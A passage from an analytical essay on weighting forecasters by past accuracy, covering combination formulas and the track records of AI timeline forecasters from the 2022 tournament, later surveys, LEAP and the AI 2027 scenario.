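The usual remedy is trimming, which sets negative weights to zero and rescales the rest. In the example, this leaves only the better forecaster, with a variance of 1 instead of 0.84. Users accept the higher variance because trimmed weights change less from one record to another. Radchenko and colleagues argue that zero is an arbitrary floor, and they used past data to choose one, often below zero, for forecasters in a European Central Bank survey. Compared with equal weights, this improved accuracy by more than 10% for inflation, up to 20% for economic growth and more than 20% for unemployment. So negative weights can be useful, at least where people repeatedly forecast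 the same few quantities.

### Weights that ignore correlations

Bates and Granger also proposed inverse-error weights, which treat the forecasters' errors as uncorrelated. If *m*ᵢ is forecaster *i*'s past mean squared error, then

*w*ᵢ = (1/*m*ᵢ) / Σⱼ (1/*m*ⱼ).

Leaving out the correlations between forecasters' errors means that each forecaster needs only one number, and the weights can never be negative. Later comparisons mostly favoured this approach, and *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* supports it with simulations.

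Users can adjust how strongly the weights respond to past errors by raising each *m*ᵢ to a power *k*. If two forecasters have mean squared errors of 1 and 2, the better one gets a weight of 0.50 when *k* is 0 (equal weights), 0.67 when *k* is 1 and 0.80 when *k* is 2.

Inverse-error weights tend towards equality because part of every forecaster's error comes from events that nobody could have foreseen. Suppose this part has a variance of 4, and two forecasters' own mistakes, independent of each other, add 1 and 2. Their mean squared errors are then 5 and 6, so their inverse-error weights are 0.55 and 0.45. The optimal weights are 2/3 and 1/3, because the unforeseeable part affects both forecasters equally and no weighting can remove it. On very unpredictable questions, inverse-error weights therefore understate real differences in skill. This may be an advantage when the record is short,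 since it limits how much weight a forecaster gains from a lucky streak.

Discounted weights use the same formula but count recent errors more. Wang and colleagues multiply the squared error from period *t* by γ*ᵗ* before summing, with γ at least 1. If γ is 1.15 and the periods are years, an error from five years ago counts half as much as one from this year. A rolling window is a cruder version that counts the last few errors fully and ignores the rest. Either way, the user must choose one more number, and the weights are effectively based on fewer questions.

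Rank-based weights depend only on how the forecasters are ordered by past accuracy. A common rule makes each weight proportional to one over the forecaster's rank, so three forecasters get 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. One disastrous forecast can at worst put someone last, which still leaves them a weight of 2/11. But the best forecaster gets 6/11 whether they lead by a little or a lot. A handful of questions may be enough to rank the forecasters, but two with nearly equal scores can swap places after a single new result.

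### Weights from a regression

Another approach is to regress past outcomes on past forecasts:

*y* = *a* + *b*₁*f*₁ + … + *b*_N*f*_N + error.

Here *y* is the outcome, each *f* is a forecast and each *b* is its weight. Least squares finds the values of *a* and the weights that would have made the squared errors smallest. Clive Granger and Ramu Ramanathan showed in 1984 that if *a* is zero and the weights must add up to 1, this gives the estimated optimal weights. They preferred to drop both restrictions, so that the constant *a* can correct a bias that all the forecasters share. If everyone's forecast dates have been two years too late on past questions, *a* moves the combined date two years earlier, which no set of weights adding up to 1 could do.

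The regression has to estimate *N* + 1 numbers from forecasts that are often close to copies of one another. Wang and colleagues cite comparisons in which regressions restricted to non-negative weights were at least as accurate as the simple average and more accurate than other regressions. The outcomes also have to be on a common scale, so a regression can't mix a test score in per cent with the date of a product release unless somebody converts one into the other.

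Bias mattered a great deal in another of Bates and Granger's examples, which combined two forecasts of an output index for the gas, electricity and water sector. One model extrapolated a straight line and the other a constant growth rate. Their squared errors from 1950 to 1965 totalled 263 and 84, according to the recalculated figures that Clements reports. The best fixed weights in hindsight were 0.16 on the straight line and 0.84 on constant growth, which reduced the total to 79. Most of that gain came from combining opposite biases, since the straight line was too low on average and constant growth too high. When each year's forecasts were corrected for the model's average past error, constant growth alone had a total of 77, and the best weight on the straight line became −0.22.

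### Weights from log scores

These formulas all use single-number forecasts, but most scored AI questions ask for probabilities. A probability forecast can be graded by its log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so higher is better. There are two common ways to turn log scores into weights.

Bayesian model averaging starts with a prior weight for each forecaster, often equal, and multiplies it by the probability the forecaster gave to each outcome in turn:

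*w*ᵢ ∝ πᵢ × *p*ᵢ(outcome 1) × *p*ᵢ(outcome 2) × …

Here πᵢ is the prior weight. The product is the exponential of the total log score, so only totals matter. An optimal prediction pool instead searches for the weights that would have given the *combined* forecast the highest total log score:

maximise Σ*_t* log [Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ(outcome *t*)],

with no negative weights and a total of 1.

These methods can give very different weights. Suppose Ann and Ben forecast ten questions. On six of them, Ann assigns a probability of 90% to the actual outcome and Ben assigns 30%. On the other four, Ann assigns 20% and Ben 80%. Ann's total log score is −7.07 and Ben's is −8.12, so Bayesian model averaging with equal priors gives Ann a weight of 0.74. The optimal pool gives her 0.60. If the same pattern continues for fifty questions, her weight rises to 0.995 under Bayesian model averaging but stays at 0.60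 in the optimal pool.

Bayesian model averaging behaves like this because it assumes that one forecaster has the right probabilities and that the only task is to identify that forecaster. Ben therefore gets no credit for being useful where Ann is wrong. After ten questions, the optimal pool would have scored −5.78 in hindsight and equal weights −5.84, both better than the −5.91 from Bayesian model averaging.

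Qian, Rolling and colleagues (2015), in *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, distinguish between trying to match the best single forecaster and trying to beat every forecaster with the best combination. Bayesian model averaging suits the first aim, while optimal and regression weights suit the second, which takes far more data. Neither aim is always right, and Qian and colleagues think some of the puzzle comes from people using a method designed for one aim when the other would suit the forecasts better.

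Bayesian model averaging also treats every question as separate evidence. If one unexpectedly capable AI model settles ten questions about test scores, multiplying the probabilities a forecaster gave to the ten outcomes counts the same surprise ten times.

### Which errors to count

Using any of these formulas requires choosing a score first. The usual choices for yes/no questions are the log score and the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 for yes and 0 for no). A lower Brier score is better. Suppose one forecaster gave a 10% probability to an event that then happened, and another gave it 1%. Their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.98, which are not far apart, but their log scores are −2.3 and −4.6. A forecaster who gave 0% gets a Brier score of 1 and a log score of minus infinity, which permanently reduces their weight in Bayesian model averaging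 to zero.

There is a case for using the log score for AI timelines, because the difference between a 1% and a 10% chance of AGI within a few years matters a great deal. With only a few questions, though, one confident mistake can determine the result. Capping probabilities at, say, 1% and 99% before scoring limits the penalty for such a mistake, but the choice of cap also affects the weights.

The choice of which past questions to count can matter even more. In the gas, electricity and water example, the straight-line model had the better record until 1962. Clements prints the errors for each year, so we can work out how different weights would have performed for someone who began combining the two models in 1958 and used only the errors already known at each point.

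| Weights used for 1958–65 | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| Constant growth alone | 52 |
| Inverse-error, previous four years, updated yearly | 68 |
| Inverse-error, all earlier years, updated yearly | 81 |
| Equal weights | 89 |
| Inverse-error, fixed after 1957 | 122 |
| Optimal weights, fixed after 1957 | 214 |

The optimal weights did worst because they put 0.93 on the straight line just before its errors grew. Someone who extrapolates steady AI progress could likewise build a better record than someone who expects acceleration, and lose the advantage only when progress accelerates. Updating the weights helped here, and using a short window helped more. But this series suits short windows unusually well, because the models' relative accuracy changed and did not change back. Wang and colleagues warn that very short windows make the weights noisy, and that discounting old errors works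 poorly when nothing fundamental has changed.

Forecasters who answered different questions are harder to compare. Suppose Ann's average Brier score is 0.05 on easy questions and Ben's is 0.20 on hard ones. Weighting them by the inverse of their raw scores would give Ann 0.80 of the total weight. Now suppose the median forecaster scored 0.06 on Ann's questions and 0.24 on Ben's. Ann and Ben each scored a sixth lower than the median forecaster, so weights based on ratios would be equal. Measured by differences, Ben did better, because he beat the median by 0.04 and Ann beat it by 0.01. Either comparison is fairer than using the raw scores, but there is no neutral way to choose between them.

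Scoring should also account for timing, since a forecast made a week before a question resolves is much easier than one made a year before. The cleanest solution is to compare forecasters only on questions they all answered at about the same time. Elliott and Liao restricted their comparisons to shared quarters, and Cooke's method for expert panels has every expert answer the same test questions. For forecasters who chose their own questions on different platforms, this restriction may leave almost no questions to score.

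### What a handful of scored questions allows

Suppose six AI forecasters have all answered the same five resolved questions, with answers given as numbers on a common scale wherever a formula requires it.

| Scheme | What the user must estimate | Result with six forecasters and five questions |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weights | 21 variances and covariances | Impossible, because the estimated matrix has no inverse |
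| Regression, weights adding up to 1 | 5 free weights | Normally fits all five outcomes exactly, whatever the forecasters' skill |
| Regression with a constant and free weights | 7 coefficients | No unique answer |
| Inverse-error weights | 6 mean squared errors | Computable |
| Discounted weights | 6 discounted errors and a discount rate | Computable, from even less information |
| Rank-based weights | An order | Computable |
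| Bayesian model averaging | 6 total log scores | Computable |
| Optimal prediction pool | 5 free weights | Computable, but may leave most forecasters with zero |

The schemes that account for shared errors are therefore the ones that fail. Trimming or shrinkage (moving the weights part of the way back towards equality) can produce a usable answer from such a record, but much of that answer then comes from the added restriction. The remaining schemes are mostly inverse-error weights, ranks and Bayesian model averaging, which judge each forecaster separately. If six forecasters have equal records, but five hold nearly the same view and the sixth has an independent one, these schemes give the shared view about five-sixths of the weight.

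A weight can also be computed from too few questions to be reliable. Suppose Ann gives 80% probability to the outcome that occurred on each of five yes/no questions, and Ben gives 60%. Bayesian model averaging gives Ann a weight of 0.81. If one outcome had gone the other way, her weight would have been 0.61.

Many sources of AI timeline forecasts, including most of the explicit models, have no scored questions. The only available measure of their error is their own stated uncertainty, and some pooling rules use it without the user noticing. *Combining Forecasts – Forty Years Later* (Wallis, 2011) considers the geometric average of normal curves, taken from their heights at each date. Even with equal weights, the centre of the combined curve is an average of the forecasters' central dates, weighted by one over each forecaster's stated variance. If one forecaster says 2035, give or take 5 years,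 and another says 2055, give or take 10, the combined date is 2039. The first forecaster gets four-fifths of the weight because they stated half as much uncertainty. That is reasonable if both are calibrated, but otherwise it rewards overconfidence. A more cautious choice is to assign unscored forecasters the typical error of the scored ones, so that they neither gain nor lose much from having no record.

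## What track record AI forecasters have

Nearly all the resolved AI questions that could be used to weight forecasters by past accuracy date from 2022 or later. They mostly concern test scores, company revenue and a few mathematical milestones. The cleanest set comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose participants answered within the same few months.

### Thirty-eight questions from the 2022 tournament

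Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to answer 172 questions, some about the next two or three years and others about catastrophes by 2100. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved, on subjects including nuclear weapons, renewable energy and AI benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI models).

Superforecasters and experts did about equally well. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the scores follow a bell curve, that is the gap between the 50th and the 57th percentile. A comparison sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile of participants. This record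 would justify giving the public's forecasts very little weight, but it gives almost no reason to weight experts and superforecasters differently.

Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual forecasts, more than five times the gap between the groups. Combining everyone's forecasts therefore helped much more than picking the more accurate group. Accuracy varies more between individuals than between groups, so weighting individuals separately might still help, but some of that variation is luck.

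Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast showed weak signs of beating the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule. Any scheme that computed weights from these 38 questions would therefore rank the trend rule among the better forecasters. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen, or quantities that move slowly. Doing well on such questions doesn't show that a rule can predict when something as disruptive as AGI will arrive.

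### Four surprises, or one

The groups look less equal on AI questions alone. The institute highlights four outcomes. Three are large language models' scores on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth is a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

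| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Bayesian model averaging multiplies each group's probabilities together. The superforecasters' product is about 0.00003 and the experts' is about 0.002, a ratio of 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. If the groups started with equal weights, the experts now have 98% of the weight.

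But all four outcomes followed from the rapid improvement of language models, so anyone who underestimated that improvement was likely to miss all four. If we count them as one surprise of average size, the ratio is the fourth root of 65, or about 2.8 to 1, and the experts' weight is 74%.

The choice changes the combined forecast. The tournament also asked for the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave 1% and experts gave 9%. A linear pool of the two forecasts gives the following results.

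| How the four outcomes count | Experts' weight | Pooled chance by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all (equal weights) | 50% | 5.0% |
| Inverse-error weights from Brier scores | 58% | 5.7% |
| As one surprise | 74% | 6.9% |
| As two independent surprises | 89% | 8.1% |
| As four independent surprises | 98% | 8.9% |

These figures all describe groups, so no individual expert earned the 98% weight. Weighting by group would credit an expert who gave the Olympiad result a 1% chance and penalize a superforecaster who expected it.

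The experts' advantage also disappears outside AI. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50, so inverse-error weights from that question alone would give superforecasters 64%. On the capture of carbon dioxide from the air, the experts' median was again more optimistic and further from the truth. The AI experts may have known their field better than the superforecasters did, or experts may tend to expect fast progress in whatever they study, and AI happened to be the field where it occurred. Four outcomes with a common cause are not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

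Both groups underestimated AI progress, as forecasters had in an earlier experiment. Sarma and colleagues describe how Jacob Steinhardt tracked benchmark forecasts between 2021 and 2023, when both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on MATH and similar tests.

### A survey that got the benchmarks roughly right

The pessimism was less widespread two years later. AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) describes a survey in which 421 people forecast 2025 AI progress between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the actual outcomes.

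| Question (end of 2025) | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software bugs | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

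The respondents came mostly through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Epoch AI observes that they were probably more bullish about AI than almost any other group. They still underestimated revenue by nearly half.

Some respondents gave 80% ranges, and these were about the right width. Averaged over the seven numerical questions, the ranges contained the true value about 77% of the time, though only 58% did for revenue. This is mildly reassuring, but seven outcomes are few, no matter how many people forecast each one.

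Ajeya Cotra came third in this survey. In a review on the site Planned Obsolescence, Cotra reports being too optimistic about nearly every benchmark and much too pessimistic about revenue, which Cotra forecast at $17 billion. The exception among the benchmarks was FrontierMath, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after Cotra's forecast, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. Later respondents could take the jump into account. Epoch AI found that the median FrontierMath forecast made before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, while the median made afterwards was about 10% above it. A ranking of these forecasters therefore partly reflects when they responded.

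Cotra's revenue error probably also had a cause that many other forecasters shared. The survey gave a starting level of $4.7 billion, based on an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but the true level at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Anyone who tripled the survey's figure got a forecast that was too low. Correcting the starting level would have removed only part of the error, because revenue grew almost fivefold over the following year.

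### Forecasts that events have already overtaken

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) should eventually provide a much longer record. It collects monthly forecasts from 339 experts, as well as from superforecasters and members of the public. Most of its questions are still open, but AI has already passed several of the forecast levels. Benjamin Todd (2026) compiled some of these forecasts, including his own as a panel member, in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

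| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard coding problems), 2026 | Median expert 14%, Todd 23% | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5, public 3 | 3.1 hours by 8 May 2026 |
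| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% |

The coding and task-length figures come from two Forecasting Research Institute reports on the panel, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The coding miss is smaller than it looks. A reader of the report pointed out that the test had only 15 problems at that stage, so the median expert expected AI to solve about two, and it solved five.

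Early results also make forecasters look more pessimistic than they were. If AI reaches a score of 40% in May, a forecast of 30% by December is already known to be too low, but a forecast of 60% can't be judged too high until December. A list of wrong forecasts compiled in October will therefore contain most of those that were too low and few of those that were too high. Anyone who updates forecasters' weights whenever a question resolves will likewise favour the optimists during the year and have to reverse part of that adjustment at the end.

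Even allowing for this, Todd's ranking of the groups is plausible. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress most, and that AI experts underestimated it less. Heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18. For most of Todd's own formal forecasts, the outcome fell within his stated range, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. He didn't apply a common score to everyone, so the ranking shows at best which groups were more accurate, not by how much.

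Weights from the tournament might already be out of date. In 2022 the superforecasters were more sceptical about AI than the experts. In spring 2026, LEAP asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028 and the median expert said 2030. Over the previous nine months, superforecasters had also raised their expectations of AI's impact on society about twice as much as experts had. Someone who gave experts 98% of the weight because superforecasters had expected AI to progress too slowly would move the combined date later on this question.

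Todd changed his methods too. Early in 2025 he placed many of his forecasts halfway between an older, slower trend and a newer, faster one. He also treated a rise in test scores from 10% to 12% as the natural continuation of a rise from 2% to 4%, although another doubling would take 10% to 20%. He had corrected both mistakes by the end of the year, so his early errors are fairly weak evidence of how accurate his forecasts are now.

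No ranking of individual LEAP members appears to be public yet. The Forecasting Research Institute has said it looks forward to identifying the most accurate forecasters and seeing what they believe about other topics. Until it does, LEAP's results can be used to weight groups of forecasters but not individual members.

### A famous problem in mathematics

Most resolved AI questions are about how high a score will be by a given date. Forecasts of when AI would solve a famous mathematics problem are closer to timeline forecasts. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, over 1,000 AI researchers predicted in a December 2024 survey when AI would solve a problem of this kind. Their median answer was about 2054, or 28 years too late.

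Other forecasters came closer, but it's hard to say by how much. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The experts answered in August and September 2025, a year before the event, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025). Todd gave 7% by December 2027. These forecasts give the experts a log score of −0.5 and Todd −2.7, but the experts' forecast covered 13 more years, and they might well have given less than 7% for 2027. The median forecast on Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. That question requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so OpenAI's announcement alone didn't resolve it. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years.

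Scoring these forecasts fairly would require each forecaster's full probability curve for the same event. The log score would depend on the probability the curve gave to 2026, the year the event happened. That probability can't be calculated from a median of 2054 alone, so turning even a 28-year error into a weight requires further assumptions.

### How fast the world has followed AI 2027

AI 2027 is a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI largely takes over AI research during 2027. Its makers, the AI Futures Project, graded its numerical predictions in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). They divided the actual pace of change by the predicted pace and concluded that progress in 2025 went at about 65% of the scenario's speed. Progress on SWE-bench Verified was much slower. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only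 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.

The AI Futures Project got 65% by averaging within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power and it didn't want that subject to dominate. This is a reasonable choice, and the four tournament outcomes raise the same problem. If each prediction counts equally instead, the mean is 75% and the median 84%.

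AI 2027's grade has also changed quickly. In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70–90%. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) considered an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with around 80% of the speed-up due to AI. If METR is right, AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. These grades cover different measures, so they don't contradict each other, but anyone who weighted forecasts by the February grade would have treated AI 2027 as clearly too fast.

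It is also unclear whose forecasts the scenario's accuracy reflects. Todd notes that the scenario described its makers' most likely path, which was faster than their median forecasts. Lifland's own median for an AI as good as the best human programmers was 2030, while the timelines model behind the scenario gave December 2028, so a score for the scenario doesn't measure the accuracy of Lifland's probability distribution.

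The choice of predictions can determine whether forecasters look too slow or too fast. Todd's selection suggests that they are too slow, but AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) suggests the opposite. This small site grades the loudest public predictions and lists five as settled. One came true, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. The other four were too early, including Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Hit-or-miss grading also doesn't distinguish a prediction that comes true six months late from one that comes true decades late.

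### From next year's scores to the date of AGI

There is a good argument that these records are relevant to forecasts of arrival dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead forecast when AI will be so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their simplest model starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the engineers' work. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is now 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that the milestone requires an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the milestone in May 2028.

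If the doubling time is ten months, the milestone moves to early 2030. Someone who habitually misjudges growth rates will get both next year's uplift and the arrival date wrong in the same direction. Lifland and colleagues build similar forecasts from revenue and METR's measure of task length, so scoring forecasts of those quantities tests part of the reasoning behind their dates.

Scoring forecasts of task length doesn't test assumptions about what length the milestone requires. Lifland and colleagues admit that they don't know what that length is, or whether any finite length is enough. If task length doubles every seven months, raising the requirement from a month of human work to a year delays the milestone by about two years. Two forecasters could therefore agree exactly on the task length for 2027 and still disagree by two years about when the milestone will arrive.

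Such disagreements are common. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree largely about how much benchmarks reveal about progress towards AGI, so better benchmark forecasts wouldn't show which of them is right. The 2025 survey allows a rough test. Epoch AI split the respondents into those who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 and those who expected this later, and compared the two groups' scores on the five benchmarks. The group with later dates did slightly better, with a mean score of 0.059 against −0.014, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.39). Since 90% of the respondents expected the milestone by 2040, the test included few people with Erdil's views.

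In the tournament, participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions also had close to zero correlation with their estimates of various long-run risks by 2100, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. If accurate forecasters are as likely to hold high estimates as low ones, giving them more weight leaves the average roughly unchanged. Their long-run forecasts may still be better, but nobody can score those yet. The result also concerns risks rather than arrival dates, and accuracy on all subjects rather than on AI alone. Still, I expect the same for timelines wherever people agree about the near future and disagree about what follows. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes this pattern among the tournament's participants, who agreed much more about near-term AI outcomes than about the risks.

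Research on forecasting skill supports weighting forecasters by past accuracy mainly when the new questions are of the same kind as those they were scored on. Sarma and colleagues cite a US government tournament, held from 2011 to 2015, which showed that tracking accuracy can identify people who do substantially better than the baselines. But *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, says that superforecasters' ability in one field doesn't necessarily carry over to another, and that experts are often poor forecasters in their own field.

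AI systems could soon have far longer records than any person, because they can answer thousands of questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best AI systems are now statistically level with superforecasters on its standard test. But Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still need to learn how this success declines on less traditional questions. A long record would make it easy to measure an AI forecaster's skill on ordinary questions, but its skill at predicting when AGI will arrive would remain as uncertain as a human's.

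The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, when the Forecasting Research Institute will be able to check whether people who were accurate over three years were also accurate over eight. On the question of whether Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists, the experts gave a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%. If the two groups start with equal weight, a yes will raise the experts' weight to 90%, while a no will raise the superforecasters' weight to only 52%.

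## How long a track record the weights need

The 2022 tournament provides 38 resolved questions across all subjects and four prominent outcomes on AI. Whether records of that length can support performance weights depends on how much the optimal weights would improve on equal weights, and on how much of that improvement is lost when the weights have to be estimated.

### Why estimated weights lose

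In the earlier example, two unbiased forecasters have uncorrelated errors with variances of 1 and 2. Their combined forecast has an error variance of 0.667 with the optimal weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and 0.75 with equal weights. If the first forecaster's weight differs from 2/3 by *d* in either direction, the error variance rises by 3*d*², where 3 is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts. Equal weights always differ from the optimal weights by 1/6, which adds 0.083. For estimated weights, the difference varies with the track record used, so they beat equal weights on average only if their root-mean-square difference from the optimal weights is less than 1/6.

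When a regression on *T* resolved questions sets the weights for two forecasters, each weight typically misses its best value by about √(0.667 / (3*T*)). That is 0.24 with four questions, 0.17 with eight and 0.11 with twenty. If one forecaster has twice the error variance of the other and their errors are independent, equal weights also miss by 0.17. Even with that difference in accuracy, the regression needs roughly eight questions to match equal weights.

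Smith and Wallis made this the standard explanation of the forecast combination puzzle. They derived an approximate variance for the estimated weight, ran simulations and re-examined one of Stock and Watson's data sets. They concluded that the advantage of equal weights in that data set was too small to matter in practice. Some of the puzzle may therefore come from researchers counting near-ties as losses for estimated weights.

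Estimated weights can be unstable. *Forecast Combination with Multiple Models and Expert Correlations* (Soule, 2019) describes a 1986 study of four forecasts of American economic growth, in which the researcher re-estimated the optimal weights every quarter from the previous 20 quarters. The four weights added up to 1.0, yet a single forecast's weight could change by as much as 1.0 from one quarter to the next.

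Weights estimated from a track record are random, because the record could have turned out differently. The usual derivation of optimal weights treats them as fixed, so *The forecast combination puzzle* (Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, 2016) repeats it with random weights. Let *f*₁ and *f*₂ be two unbiased forecasts and *w* the estimated weight on the first. The average error of the combination is then cov(*w*, *f*₁ − *f*₂), the covariance between the weight and the difference between the forecasts. This covariance can be nonzero, so a combination of two unbiased forecasts can be biased.

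Suppose Ann extrapolates recent AI progress, while Ben's dates are always right. After a period of fast progress, Ann's record looks good and she gets a weight of 0.7, but her next date is two years too early. After a slow period, she gets a weight of 0.3 and her next date is two years too late. If fast and slow periods are equally common, neither forecaster is biased. But the combined date is 1.4 years early after fast periods and 0.6 years late after slow ones, so on average it is 0.4 years early.

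If the weight is independent of the forecasts, this bias disappears, but the combination's variance still rises by var(*w*) × var(*f*₁ − *f*₂). In their simulations Claeskens and colleagues found that the bias was negligible and the extra variance did the damage. They generated artificial series, forecast each one in two ways and estimated the weights from 30 observations, repeating this a million times for each setting. Three of the settings show the pattern:

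| Worse forecast's error variance, as a multiple of the better's | Equal weights | Inverse-error weights | Estimated optimal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.032 | 1.034 | 1.067 |
| 1.3 | 1.464 | 1.441 | 1.464 |
| 2.3 | 2.706 | 2.320 | 2.284 |

The last three columns give the error variance of the combination. When the two forecasts were equally accurate, estimating the optimal weights made the combination about 3.5% worse than equal weights, while inverse-error weights cost almost nothing. When one forecast was much better, both kinds of weights beat equality comfortably. (The correlation between the errors also differs between the rows, so accuracy is not the only thing that changes.)

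### Is estimation error the whole story?

Qian and colleagues accept that estimation error matters but think people blame it for too much. Besides the mismatch between methods and aims, they point to structural breaks, after which old errors no longer indicate good weights. They also note that researchers usually discard poor forecasts before combining the rest. Those left are about equally good, so equal weights start close to the optimum. Adding one poor or redundant forecast can make the simple average much worse. Researchers may also say little about the simple average when it does worse than other methods, which would make it look more robust than it is.

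Their paper also shows that the unavoidable estimation error depends on the aim. If the aim is to match the best single forecaster, the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of forecasters and shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of questions in the record. If the aim is to find the best combination, the error grows almost in proportion to the number of forecasters when the record is long. When the record has fewer questions than the square of the number of forecasters (fewer than 36 for six forecasters), the error falls only slightly faster than one over the square root of the number of questions.

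*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* raises a different objection. Standard tests of whether one combination is more accurate than another have low power in this setting, so they often miss a real difference. A researcher can then wrongly conclude that optimal weights are no better than equal ones. The paper shows that more efficient estimation avoids the problem where it is feasible, and illustrates this with daily financial returns.

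Markets provide about 250 daily returns a year, but AI forecasting provides only a handful of comparable outcomes, and efficient estimation can't make up for the missing data. Qian and colleagues' points mostly favour equal weights for AI too, because anyone assembling timeline forecasts will probably leave out the obviously bad ones, and the relative accuracy of experts and superforecasters may already have changed since 2022.

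### A threshold for the gain

Estimation error can explain the puzzle only if the optimal weights have little to offer in the first place. Elliott and Liao therefore compare the possible gain with the cost of estimation. Let *V*ₑ be the combination's expected squared error with equal weights and *V*ₒ its expected squared error with the optimal weights. With *m* forecasters and *T* resolved questions, regression weights that add up to 1 have an expected squared error of about

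*V*ₒ × [1 + (*m* − 1)/*T*].

The factor is *m* − 1 because the last weight follows from the others. Estimated weights therefore pay, on average, only if

*V*ₑ/*V*ₒ − 1 > (*m* − 1)/*T*.

For the two forecasters with error variances of 1 and 2, the gain on the left is 0.75/0.667 − 1 = 12.5%. The added error on the right is 1/*T*, which equals the gain at eight questions. The rule also fits Claeskens and colleagues' simulations. For two forecasts and 30 observations, it predicts 3.3% added error, and the simulations showed 3–4% when the forecasts were similarly accurate.

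The rule assumes that the forecasters are unbiased, that the variances and correlations of their errors stay constant, and that the user fits the weights by regression. Elliott and Liao describe this as the best case for estimation. If the error pattern changes, even a long record can lead to the wrong weights. Questions settled by the same surprise also provide less evidence than the same number of independent questions.

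The formula also understates the error added by estimating weights from a short record. If the forecast errors follow a normal distribution, standard regression theory puts the proportional increase in squared error at (*m* − 1)/(*T* − *m*) instead. This raises the break-even point for the two forecasters from eight questions to ten. Elliott and Liao's simulations agree with the stricter formula. In one of them, eight forecasters had 100 past questions, and the optimal weights would have given a squared error of 1.375. Estimated weights gave 1.480, as the stricter formula predicts, while the approximation predicts 1.471.

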